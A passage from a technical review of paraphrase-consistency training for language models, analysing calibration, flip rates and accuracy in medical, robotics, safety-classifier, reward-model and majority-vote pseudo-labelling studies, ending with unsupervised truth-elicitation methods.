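The experiment did not measure calibration. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, did measure it for a later version, trained with the combined loss on 2,000 examples. They compared it with the original model and with a version that had added weights in all 34 layers:

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
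|---|---|---|---|
| **PadChest, 861 questions** | | | |
| Original model | 78.7% | 0.159 | 0.174 |
| Layers 15–19 trained | 91.4% | 0.111 | 0.075 |
| All layers trained | 66.2% | 0.269 | 0.290 |
| **MIMIC-CXR, 196 questions** | | | |
| Original model | 84.7% | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Layers 15–19 trained | 80.6% | 0.109 | 0.127 |
| All layers trained | 84.2% | 0.129 | 0.139 |

On PadChest, calibration improved where accuracy rose and worsened where it fell. The improvement also depends on the random starting point. Across five training runs of the layer 15–19 version, each with a different starting point, accuracy on PadChest ranged from 52% to 92%, so the version in the table is close to the best of the five. There is also a simpler way to improve calibration. Dividing every margin by a single constant, fitted on held-out questions, reduced the ECE on PadChest from 0.111 to 0.036 without changing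 any answer.

A model can also become more consistent by relying less on the image. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) asked the same three kinds of model 98 MIMIC-CXR questions with and without the X-ray. The flip rate, here the share of questions where at least one of five paraphrases changed the answer, fell from 42.9% for the original model to 20.4% with layers 15–19 trained and 4.1% with all layers trained. Meanwhile, the share of questions whose answer stayed the same under every wording and also without the image rose from 25.5% to 58.2% and then 78.6%.

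The middle figure is less alarming than it looks, because if a model without the image always answers yes, even a perfect radiologist would match it on half of a balanced set. The 78.6% is harder to dismiss. It fits with the larger tests in *PSF-Med*, where the version with all layers trained had the lowest flip rate on MIMIC-CXR, at 3.3%, but was right on only 40.0% of PadChest questions, against 59.0% for the original model. Absolute figures are hard to compare across these papers, since *Consistent but Dangerous* gives the original model 42.3% accuracy on a PadChest set of 861 questions, while the calibration study gives it 78.7% on a set of the same size. Their accounts of the training also differ, since *Consistent but Dangerous* describes a loss with only the agreement term.

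### What the agreement term adds to labels

If a developer has correct labels, the agreement term may be unnecessary. The cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model assigns 100% probability to the correct answer under both wordings, which also makes the agreement loss zero. The agreement term can make a difference only while the model doesn't fit the labels perfectly, and it then pulls the model's answers to the two wordings toward each other, regardless of which is closer to the truth. The MedGemma experiment had no version trained on labels alone, so we can't tell which term reduced the flips.

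A study of robot control made that comparison. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, worked with OpenVLA, a model that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. Its makers had trained it for this benchmark on ten tasks with one fixed instruction each, and rewording the instruction cut its success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. Li and colleagues trained it further on the same demonstrations, whose recorded movements serve as the correct labels, but with 210 reworded instructions. A control received the same amount of extra training on the original wordings. Another version added a symmetric KL term. The figures are success rates in per cent, from 250 attempts each:

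| | Original wording | Paraphrase | Paraphrase withheld from training | Wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 2.4 |
| Original wordings only | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 | – |
| Reworded instructions | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 2.8 |
| Reworded instructions and agreement term | 84.4 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 4.8 |

For the last column, the researchers gave the robot the instruction for a different task, the same kind of check as removing the X-ray. A model that had become stable by ignoring its instructions would still have completed the original task, but this one almost never did.

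Training on reworded instructions removed nearly all of the loss, and the agreement term had no measurable further effect. Adding the term changed success on paraphrased instructions by −2.0 points (95% interval −7.2 to +3.2), so a small effect in either direction remains possible. The version with the term was also trained on the original wording half of the time, so its closest match is a run with half of the instructions reworded. That run succeeded on 78.4% of paraphrases, compared with 81.6% with the term. Li and colleagues conclude that training on the same correct movements for both wordings was already making the two sets of predictions more similar.

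Results from language tasks are mixed. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a consistency loss to a classifier that sorts user requests by intent. Accuracy fell from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, but both changes were within noise. The classifier's ordinary training already groups examples that share a label, which may leave little for a consistency loss to improve.

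Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence for the term in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. They trained models to interpret commands to voice assistants, combining labels for the original and altered commands with a penalty much like the symmetric KL. On average, this recovered 59% of the performance lost to altered wording in recognising what the user wanted, and 69% in picking out details such as times and dates. It also beat training on altered commands without the penalty, while using a tenth as many altered commands. An agreement term may therefore be useful when reworded examples are scarce.

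*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) retested that method on four newer models and found that its gains on the training tasks did not carry over to the test tasks. Training on several phrasings of each instruction gave the highest accuracy. Neither approach reliably reduced the variation between wordings on individual examples. Sadrieh found that different phrasings often push the same model weight in opposite directions during training. Resolving those conflicts before each update nearly halved the variation in models where all weights could be trained, with little loss of accuracy.

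Labels do not guarantee that stability and accuracy will rise together, either. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions labelled with correct answers, having each model paraphrase the question and check that its choice still held. On general knowledge, accuracy and consistency rose for all three. On maths, Llama 3.1 8B became more consistent, on a score based on how much accuracy varies across three wordings, but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 34.4% to 40.5%, while its consistency fell slightly.

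A drop of five points on 1,071 maths questions is probably not due to chance, but its cause is unclear because Choi gave the trained and untrained models different prompts and did not train any model on the same questions without the paraphrasing step. Llama's gain in consistency is also doubtful. Choi kept only questions on which the untrained Llama 3.1 8B did well under some wordings and worse under others, so almost any change to the model or the prompt would tend to make it look more consistent.

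## Safety classifiers whose calibration improved under paraphrase training

Training for agreement can improve calibration even without ground-truth labels. The main evidence comes from *Guarding the Meaning*, by Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research. The paper studies *guard models*, classifiers that read a chatbot's response and estimate the probability that it is safe. A response that scores below 0.5 is classified as unsafe.

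Guard models are often overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 32% on BeaverTails, a set of responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. Guard models are also sensitive to wording. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, a model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

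### One target for each set of paraphrases

The training data came from Qwen 1.5 4B, a small Alibaba model. It responded to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection made for testing hate-speech detection, then reworded each response several times and discarded the rewordings that it judged to have a different meaning. The guard model scored every version in a set. From these scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$ the procedure computed a single target $\hat p$, and the loss was the average distance from it:

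$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

Pinneri and Louizos used LoRA to train six guard models. They used the human labels in BeaverTails to test the result, but not in this training. With their preferred target, the figures before and after training were:

| Model | Average flip rate (%) | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 68.7 → 72.0 | 0.283 → 0.185 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 72.5 → 74.5 | 0.256 → 0.183 |
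| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 79.9 → 79.8 | 0.047 → 0.089 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 80.8 → 82.9 | 0.087 → 0.127 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 48.0 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.423 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 47.7 → 49.1 | 0.483 → 0.444 |
| Average | 36.1 → 14.9 | 66.3 → 67.9 | 0.273 → 0.242 |

Accuracy rose in five of the six models, and ECE fell in four. The paper's headline figure is a reduction in ECE of up to 40%, but the largest reduction in its per-model results is 35%, for Llama Guard 1B. Average ECE fell by 11%. Calibration got worse in both of IBM's Granite models, which were the best calibrated before training, and ECE nearly doubled in the smaller one.

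The way flip rates were averaged makes their improvement less certain. Pinneri and Louizos sorted the original responses into three bands by score: up to 0.25, the middle, and 0.75 or more. For each band, they calculated the share of responses whose verdict changed under at least one paraphrase, then averaged the three shares equally. This average can fall merely because responses move from one band to another. For example, *temperature scaling*, the division by a constant that recalibrated MedGemma, changes no verdicts, yet it cut ShieldGemma 2B's average flip rate from 35% to 1%.

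The paper also splits the responses at a single threshold of 0.5. After training, responses first judged unsafe flipped less often in all six models, but responses first judged safe flipped more often in five. For Llama Guard 1B, the flip rate fell from 79.5% to 36.8% among "unsafe" responses and rose from 1.3% to 2.9% among "safe" ones. The smallest counts that fit the "unsafe" percentages are 31 of 39 responses before training and 32 of 87 after. If those are the real counts, about as many "unsafe" responses flipped after training as before, but the model judged more than twice as many responses unsafe.

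Results were also mixed on styles that were absent from the training data. Pinneri and Louizos had responses rewritten as legalese, melodrama, pirate talk and mock Shakespeare. Among responses with a confident "safe" score, flips became rarer in three models and more common in the other three, including Granite Guardian 8B, where they rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

### Why the target was not a plain average

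Pinneri and Louizos compared three ways of setting the target: the mean of the scores, their median, and their own "skew-aware" target, which produced the results above. The mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but partly because it pushed scores towards "safe", leaving some models with no responses in the lowest band. With the mean, accuracy fell on average by 0.7% of its starting value in the three larger models and by 1.3% in the smaller ones. With the skew-aware target, it rose by 2.8% and 2.4%, or about 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

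The push towards "safe" may come from how the training sets its targets. At every step, the procedure computes a new target from the model's current scores, so nothing holds the scores near their original values. Scores also bunch together as they approach 1, the maximum, so raising all of them is an easy way to reduce the loss, as answering yes to every question was for MedGemma. Averaging doesn't explain the push, because replacing every score in a set with the mean leaves the mean unchanged.

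To set the skew-aware target, the procedure first converts the scores to log-odds and finds their quartiles, $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$. It then computes a measure of lopsidedness called Bowley's skewness:

$$\frac{Q_1+Q_3-2Q_2}{Q_3-Q_1}$$

A clearly positive value means that a few paraphrases scored much higher than the rest. The target is then a low percentile, such as the 25th, so that a few high scores can't make the whole set look safe. If a few paraphrases scored much lower, the target is a high percentile, such as the 75th. If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is slightly below the middle, such as the 40th percentile.

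Suppose five wordings of a response get safety scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean and median are both 0.6. With a skewness of 0.09, the scores are close to symmetric, so the procedure sets the target at the 40th percentile, 0.52. If it treated the same scores as skewed to the right, the target would be 0.4, and the model would learn to call all five wordings unsafe.

The skew-aware target uses no labels, but it assumes that guard models tend to be wrong in a particular direction. In two of the three cases it leans towards "unsafe".

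### What averaging can and cannot correct

A mean target has a mathematical advantage over separate answers. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the probabilities of "yes" that a model gives under $n$ wordings of a question, $\bar p$ their mean, and $y$ the truth, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each error is the sum of two parts:

$$p_i-y=(p_i-\bar p)+(\bar p-y)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the wordings gives

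$$\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. So the average squared error of the separate answers equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. If the classifier instead gives that mean for every wording, the Brier score falls by the original variance, whether the true answer is yes or no.

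The size of the gain depends on how much the answers disagree. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to explain how best to combine AI forecasts of world events. With five forecasts per question, the best combination drew on four different models, because repeated forecasts from one model tended to share its errors. One model's answers to paraphrases of a question also tend to share its errors, which limits the gain from combining them.

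Now treat the five scores above as probabilities of "yes", and suppose that across many such questions the truth is yes 60% of the time. A model that reports probability $q$ has an expected Brier score of

$$0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2=0.24+(q-0.6)^2$$

The variance of the five scores is 0.052, so separate answers score 0.24 + 0.052 = 0.292, and their mean scores 0.24. Three of the five wordings favour yes. Training the model to be certain of that majority answer gives 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40, which is worse than no training at all. The table also shows what happens if the truth is yes only 20% of the time:

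| Answers under the five wordings | Brier, truth is yes 60% of the time | Accuracy | Brier, truth is yes 20% of the time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.292 | 52% | 0.372 | 44% |
| All 0.6 (mean) | 0.240 | 60% | 0.320 | 20% |
| All 0.52 (skew-aware) | 0.246 | 60% | 0.262 | 20% |
| All 1 (certainty in the majority) | 0.400 | 60% | 0.800 | 20% |

In the second case the scores are biased, with a mean of 0.6 instead of the correct 0.2. Averaging still improves the Brier score by 0.052, but it leaves the bias in place and lowers accuracy from 44% to 20%, because the two wordings that favoured no now favour yes. Averaging can therefore reduce the squared error while making an occasional mistake consistent across wordings. The skew-aware target does slightly worse than the mean when the scores are unbiased and clearly better when they are too high, because it happens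 to shift scores downward.

A lower Brier score does not guarantee better calibration. Averaging pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which improves calibration if they were too extreme and worsens it if they were justified. A theorem in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) shows that a weighted average of individually calibrated forecasts is underconfident if the forecasts differ. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that averaging can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, but the average may stay overconfident if they differ too little. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) describes the same pattern for groups of neural networks.

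The six guard models fit this account. The next table lists each model's temperature from temperature scaling. A value above 1 means the model was overconfident, and a value below 1 means it was underconfident. The highest value allowed seems to have been 5.

| Model | ECE before | ECE with mean target | Temperature before | Temperature after skew-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.283 | 0.262 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
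| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.229 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.047 | 0.137 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.087 | 0.101 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.483 | 0.444 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.483 | 0.464 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Training on the mean target improved calibration in the four overconfident models and worsened it in the two that needed almost no correction, so the average ECE stayed at 0.273. The drift towards "safe" may also have contributed. After skew-aware training, Llama Guard was less overconfident and the Granite models had become underconfident.

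If labelled data are available, temperature scaling can lower ECE with less compute than skew-aware training. Applied to the untrained models, it gave a lower ECE than training did in all six cases, though only narrowly for Llama Guard. In most models, combining the two methods lowered ECE further than either did alone. For Llama Guard 1B, ECE was 0.181 with temperature scaling alone, 0.186 with training alone and 0.120 with both. Granite Guardian 8B also ended up better calibrated than it began, with an ECE of 0.045, but the smaller Granite Guardian model did not.

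Using a different kind of classifier can also improve calibration without paraphrase training. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built a guard model that compares how well a text fits the labels "safe" and "unsafe", instead of predicting the label directly. Trained on labelled examples, it had an average ECE of 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

### Better judgement or a stricter threshold

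Averaging only partly explains the skew-aware results, because the skew-aware target also makes guard models stricter, which helps on BeaverTails. According to *SAFETY-J* (2024), 1,733 of the 3,021 test responses are unsafe, so a model that called everything safe would score 42.6%. Google's ShieldGemma models scored about 48% with an ECE of 0.483, which suggests that they called nearly everything safe with near certainty. Yet Lek and colleagues found that ShieldGemma 2B ranked BeaverTails responses by risk fairly well. Its threshold was in the wrong place, so lowering all of its safety scores would improve accuracy and calibration even if it understood paraphrases no better.

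Training made Llama Guard 8B stricter, but it also made the model wrongly flag more safe responses. Pinneri and Louizos report the model's accuracy and its F1 score, which combines misses with false alarms. If F1 treats "safe" as the class to detect, these figures and the label counts imply that the model let through about 780 unsafe responses before training and 670 after, while the number of safe responses it wrongly flagged rose from about 50 to 95. This is a net gain on a test where 57% of responses are unsafe. But if only 5% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, training would lower accuracy from about 94% to 91%.

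The study lacks an obvious control, which would be to give the untrained models a stricter threshold and see how much of the gain remains. The labels are also debatable. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset, reports that annotators agreed with one another about safety 82% of the time, and Granite Guardian 8B's accuracy after training was already about that high.

Related models have paid for stability with accuracy even when the training used labels. A *reward model* scores a chatbot's responses so that developers can train the chatbot to produce better ones. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained one on scored responses while penalising differences between its scores for an original and a paraphrase. They then measured how often it preferred the better of two responses, in per cent:

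| Category | Original inputs, standard training | Original inputs, with paraphrase penalty | Altered inputs, standard training | Altered inputs, with paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The altered inputs included paraphrases, typos, format changes and other edits that should not affect which response is better. In three categories, the penalty lowered accuracy on the original inputs and raised it on the altered ones. In the safety category, it lowered accuracy on both. The model still counts as more stable there because the accuracy gap between original and altered inputs shrank from 9.2 points to 5.8.

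This did not make the reward model less useful overall. When Wu and colleagues used it to improve a chatbot's responses, the results won up to 59% of comparisons against responses chosen with the standard reward model. Users and attackers write many inputs that don't resemble a benchmark, so some loss on the original wording may be acceptable. But for safety judgements, the accuracy figures show no benefit.

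### Paraphrases that change the meaning

Some supposed paraphrases differ in meaning, like the questions about the Dutch capital and seat of government. How often this happens depends on the model that writes the paraphrases and the filter that checks them. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had two annotators check each of 210 machine-written paraphrases of instructions for robots. At least one annotator found a change of meaning in 25 of them, or 12%.

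In *Guarding the Meaning*, the same model wrote and judged the paraphrases. Pinneri and Louizos tested this judge on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5, counting pairs rated 4 or higher as equivalent. Of the 301 pairs the judge accepted, 108 were not equivalent, a precision of 64%. It also missed 43% of the equivalent pairs.

The paper's main text cites a precision of over 90% on very similar pairs. By the standard of 4 or more, precision exceeds 90% only when the judge must also be at least 98% confident. With that requirement, the judge accepts only 24 pairs, 22 of them correctly. The paper describes such a confidence requirement as optional.

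The judge's 64% precision on the benchmark doesn't carry over to the training paraphrases, because only a quarter of the benchmark pairs were equivalent, while most deliberate paraphrases are. On the benchmark, the judge accepted 57% of equivalent pairs and 10% of the others. If 12% of Qwen's paraphrases had changed the meaning, as in the robot study, and the judge's error rates were the same, only about 2% of those it accepted would be wrong. The real share is probably higher, because a flawed paraphrase is harder to spot than a pair of unrelated sentences, and a model may overlook its own mistakes.

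Jeung and colleagues used a stricter check, rejecting a paraphrase if any of three models from different companies flagged a difference in meaning. This caught 24 of the 25 faulty paraphrases but removed 17 that the annotators had accepted. In the question-answering tests of Faghih and colleagues, people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic filter more than 92% of the time on every dataset. Their findings held when they kept only the paraphrases that several judge models accepted.

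Safety judgements are a hard case because tone can matter as much as literal content. Pinneri and Louizos give an example of scores becoming more stable, in which "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" is paraphrased as "They should go back to their own country". Llama Guard 8B gave the original and the paraphrase safety scores of 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 after. The original could be a statement about immigration law, while the paraphrase is a familiar taunt, so the initial gap may have been justified. Training narrowed it mainly by lowering the original sentence's score towards the paraphrase's.

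## Training on the majority answer across prompt wordings

The guard models learned a compromise between the scores they gave to different wordings. A developer can instead find the answer a model gives to most wordings and train it to give that answer to all of them. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) did this with two small language models in *Flip-Flop Consistency*. Both models became more consistent and more accurate on average, but on a few tasks their accuracy fell while their consistency rose.

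### From votes to training labels

The method, also called Flip-Flop Consistency, applies to tasks with a fixed set of possible answers. Hejabi and colleagues used 11 datasets, each with 4 to 15 prompt formats, which are templates that put the same question in different words. The model first answers each question in every format. If more than half of the formats produce the same answer, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Training then raises the probability of the pseudo-label under every format. It also averages the probabilities from the few formats that favour the pseudo-label most strongly, and moves the probabilities under the other formats towards that average. Training skips questions without a majority answer.

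Hejabi and colleagues measured performance by the *F1 score*. For a yes/no question, this is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct yes answers, $FP$ the number of wrong yes answers and $FN$ the number of wrong no answers. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 50 of 100 questions, and a model says yes to only three of them, correctly each time. Its F1 is 6/(6 + 0 + 47) = 11%, although it is right on 53% of the questions. With more than two options, researchers usually average the F1 scores of the separate options.

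On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, the agreement rate rose by 11.6 points on average and F1 by 8.9 points. On Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the gains were 14.2 and 8.0 points. Training on the majority answer alone produced most of these gains. Without the step that pulls formats towards the most confident ones, Qwen still gained 11.7 points of agreement and 8.4 of F1.

The next table gives Qwen's results by dataset, sorted by gain in F1, largest first. The last column shows *swarm distillation*, an earlier method that trains on pairs of formats. With this method, agreement fell by 0.4 points on average and F1 rose by 1.4. The F1 of the majority labels comes from a separate set of questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other F1 scores.

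| Dataset | Options | F1 of majority labels | Agreement (%) | F1 before | F1 after Flip-Flop | F1 after swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 37.8 | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 | 70.3 | 34.9 |
| ANLI R1 | 3 | 66.9 | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 | 58.4 | 38.8 |
| StoryCloze | 2 | 89.2 | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 | 96.3 | 84.7 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 57.6 | 68.9 → 77.3 | 54.4 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
| COPA | 2 | 92.8 | 81.5 → 90.7 | 81.7 | 90.8 | 81.4 |
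| ANLI R2 | 3 | 69.3 | 52.8 → 67.6 | 32.3 | 39.6 | 32.1 |
| ANLI R3 | 3 | 59.3 | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 31.0 |
| RTE | 2 | 83.1 | 85.1 → 93.4 | 77.9 | 81.6 | 78.3 |
| CB | 3 | 35.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 | 31.8 | 34.3 |
| WSC | 2 | 38.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 | 41.7 | 46.1 |
| WiC | 2 | 1.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 | 10.0 | 14.6 |

More than half of the average gain in F1 comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, and ANLI R1, where it judges whether one text follows from another. Both had weak starting scores, so a poor start doesn't rule out a large improvement.

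The HellaSwag result is hard to explain by the majority answers alone, since they scored only 37.8 and the trained model scored 70.3. Training may have taught the model something more general, such as how to handle multiple-choice prompts. Results on other datasets also suggest this. After Qwen was trained on just 300 questions from COPA, a test of cause and effect, its F1 on the ten other datasets was 11.8 points higher on average.

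Even random labels can teach a model how a task works. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, prompts containing a few examples with random labels. These prompts produced 53–93% of the accuracy gain that many correctly labelled examples gave. Hejabi and colleagues did not train a model on random labels, so it is unclear how much of their gain depended on the majority answer being correct.

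Training needed no correct answers, but the researchers used them to choose the final model, keeping the saved version with the highest F1 on a set of labelled questions. A developer without labels would need another way to decide when to stop training.

### More agreement, lower F1

In the WiC task, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Flip-Flop Consistency raised Qwen's agreement on WiC from 85.0% to 87.0%, while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. For Llama, agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% and F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8. Hejabi and colleagues found that Qwen's majority labels were least reliable on WiC, WSC (identifying which noun a pronoun refers to) and CB (judging whether a text supports or contradicts a claim).

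The WiC labels show clearly that prompt formats can agree when the model doesn't know the answer. Most formats gave the same answer on 99.6% of the questions, but the F1 of those majority answers was 1.2. If F1 treats "same meaning" as the yes answer, this score implies that the majority said yes to only about three of 996 pairs. Half of the sentence pairs in WiC match in meaning, so about half of the labels were right despite the low F1, as they would be for any model that always said no. Training on these labels teaches the model to give the same answer to every question, much as MedGemma learned to answer yes to every X-ray question.

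Swarm distillation had a higher F1 than Flip-Flop Consistency on exactly these three datasets. That would make sense if averaging preserves some of the information in the minority votes, although CB and WSC are small, with 56 and 95 test questions. The outcome also depends on the model. Llama's agreement on WSC rose from 52.3% to 88.8%, and its F1 rose from 44.7 to 54.6.

Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate calibration. Their training pushes the probability of the majority answer towards 100% under every format, even if only eight of 15 formats produced it, which can worsen the Brier score. They didn't evaluate abstention either. The datasets have no "I don't know" option, and the training excludes questions with a split vote, which a careful model might decline to answer.

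### Swarm distillation and the risk of collapse

*Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2022) introduced swarm distillation. At each step, the model answers a question in one prompt format, and training makes that answer more likely in another. Hejabi and colleagues prove that, over many random pairs of formats, this pulls the answer probabilities in each format towards the average across all formats.

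Zhou and colleagues warned that a model could end up giving every question the same answer, as MedGemma did, and they saw this happen on some datasets. To decide when to stop training without using correct labels, they monitored *Fleiss' kappa*, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\bar P-\bar P_e}{1-\bar P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the agreement rate, and $\bar P_e$ is the rate expected if the model's answers to each format were drawn at random from its overall mix. If a model answers yes 99% of the time, chance agreement is 0.99² + 0.01² = 98%, so an observed rate of 98% gives a kappa of about zero. If it answers yes half of the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an observed rate of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8.

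With this safeguard, the accuracy of the combined answer across formats rose on nine of 11 datasets for T0-3B, an older 3-billion-parameter model. The largest gain was 10.6 points on RTE, the dataset that Zhou and colleagues had used to tune the training settings.

On WSC, however, kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.46 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. Kappa can reveal when a model gives every question the same answer, but not when its answers vary between questions and are consistently wrong. When Zhou and colleagues instead used accuracy on labelled questions to decide when to stop training, the trained model beat the original on all 11 datasets, including WSC.

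Swarm distillation has also done poorly on open-ended requests. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used it on three Llama 2 chat models and estimated how often the models' responses beat those of GPT-4 Turbo. After training, performance varied less between paraphrases but was lower on average. The largest model's win rate fell from 29.2% to 26.4%. The researchers suspect that the models overfitted to their own flawed responses.

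### When the majority is right

Flip-Flop Consistency assumes that a model's correct answers fall on one option while its wrong answers are spread across several. Reinforcement learning methods that use a majority vote as the reward make the same assumption.

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question in five wordings, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

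$$\binom53 0.6^3\,0.4^2+\binom54 0.6^4\,0.4+0.6^5=0.346+0.259+0.078=0.683$$

So the majority is right 68% of the time. If the answer to each wording has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, because voting amplifies the model's existing tendency toward right or wrong answers.

Having more than two options can help because wrong answers may split the vote. Suppose the right answer has a 40% chance under each wording, and four wrong answers have 15% each. The right answer wins a strict majority 32% of the time, and some wrong answer does so 11% of the time. The other votes produce no majority, and Flip-Flop Consistency skips them. Of the labels it keeps, 75% are right, although the model is right under only 40% of wordings. This advantage disappears if the wrong answers all fall on one option, such as Sydney, as they must in the six of the 11 datasets that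 have only one wrong option.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a misconception or a habit of answering no affects many wordings at once. Some questions then get wrong answers under most wordings, while others get right answers under most. The table shows how much this matters with two options and five wordings:

| Chance that a wording gets the right answer | Average accuracy of one wording | Accuracy of the majority |
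|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 60% | 68% |
| 90% on half of the questions, 30% on the other half | 60% | 58% |
| 100% on 60% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% |

In the second row, voting raises accuracy on the easier questions from 90% to 99% but lowers it on the harder ones from 30% to 16%. Adding more wordings would lower accuracy on the harder questions further, to 5% with 15 wordings. A developer therefore can't tell from average accuracy whether majority labels will help.

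Pooling several models, as in the AI forecasts of world events, has a further advantage. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), which combined numerical estimates from language models, attributes part of the gain to models with different training data covering each other's blind spots. Taking the majority answer from a single model doesn't have that benefit.

### Coherence between different questions

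A model can easily repeat a false belief when a question is reworded, but that belief may be inconsistent with its answers to other questions. Checking whether answers to different questions are consistent might therefore distinguish true from false better than a vote across paraphrases.

An early attempt to find truth through consistency checked only whether a model's answers to a statement and its negation fit together. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, called their method *contrast-consistent search*. It attaches "yes" and "no" to each question in turn, reads the model's internal activity for both versions, and learns a rule that converts the activity into probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that each version is true. The model itself does not change. For each question, the rule minimises

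$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second prevents the rule from putting 50% on both.

Truth satisfies these conditions, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can too. For example, a rule that marks "yes" as true whenever a question mentions a city, and "no" as true otherwise, would have zero loss even though it is unrelated to the right answers. In their experiments, the method tended to find whichever feature was most prominent in the model's activity. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to fix this by grouping similar examples and adjusting the activity separately within each group, so that prominent but irrelevant features would stand out less.

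The best case for coherence as a guide to truth is *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic. Their method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), looks for a set of true/false labels $y_i$ for many statements $x_i$ that maximises

$$U=\alpha\sum_i\log P(y_i\mid x_i,\text{all other labelled statements})-I$$

The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is how confidently a base model predicts each label from all the others. $I$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths problem both labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

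Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. In each pair, one claim must be true and the other false. Labels that treat honesty and correct code alike are more mutually predictable. The opposite labels would be equally predictable from one another, so the method also relies on the model's understanding of "harmless".

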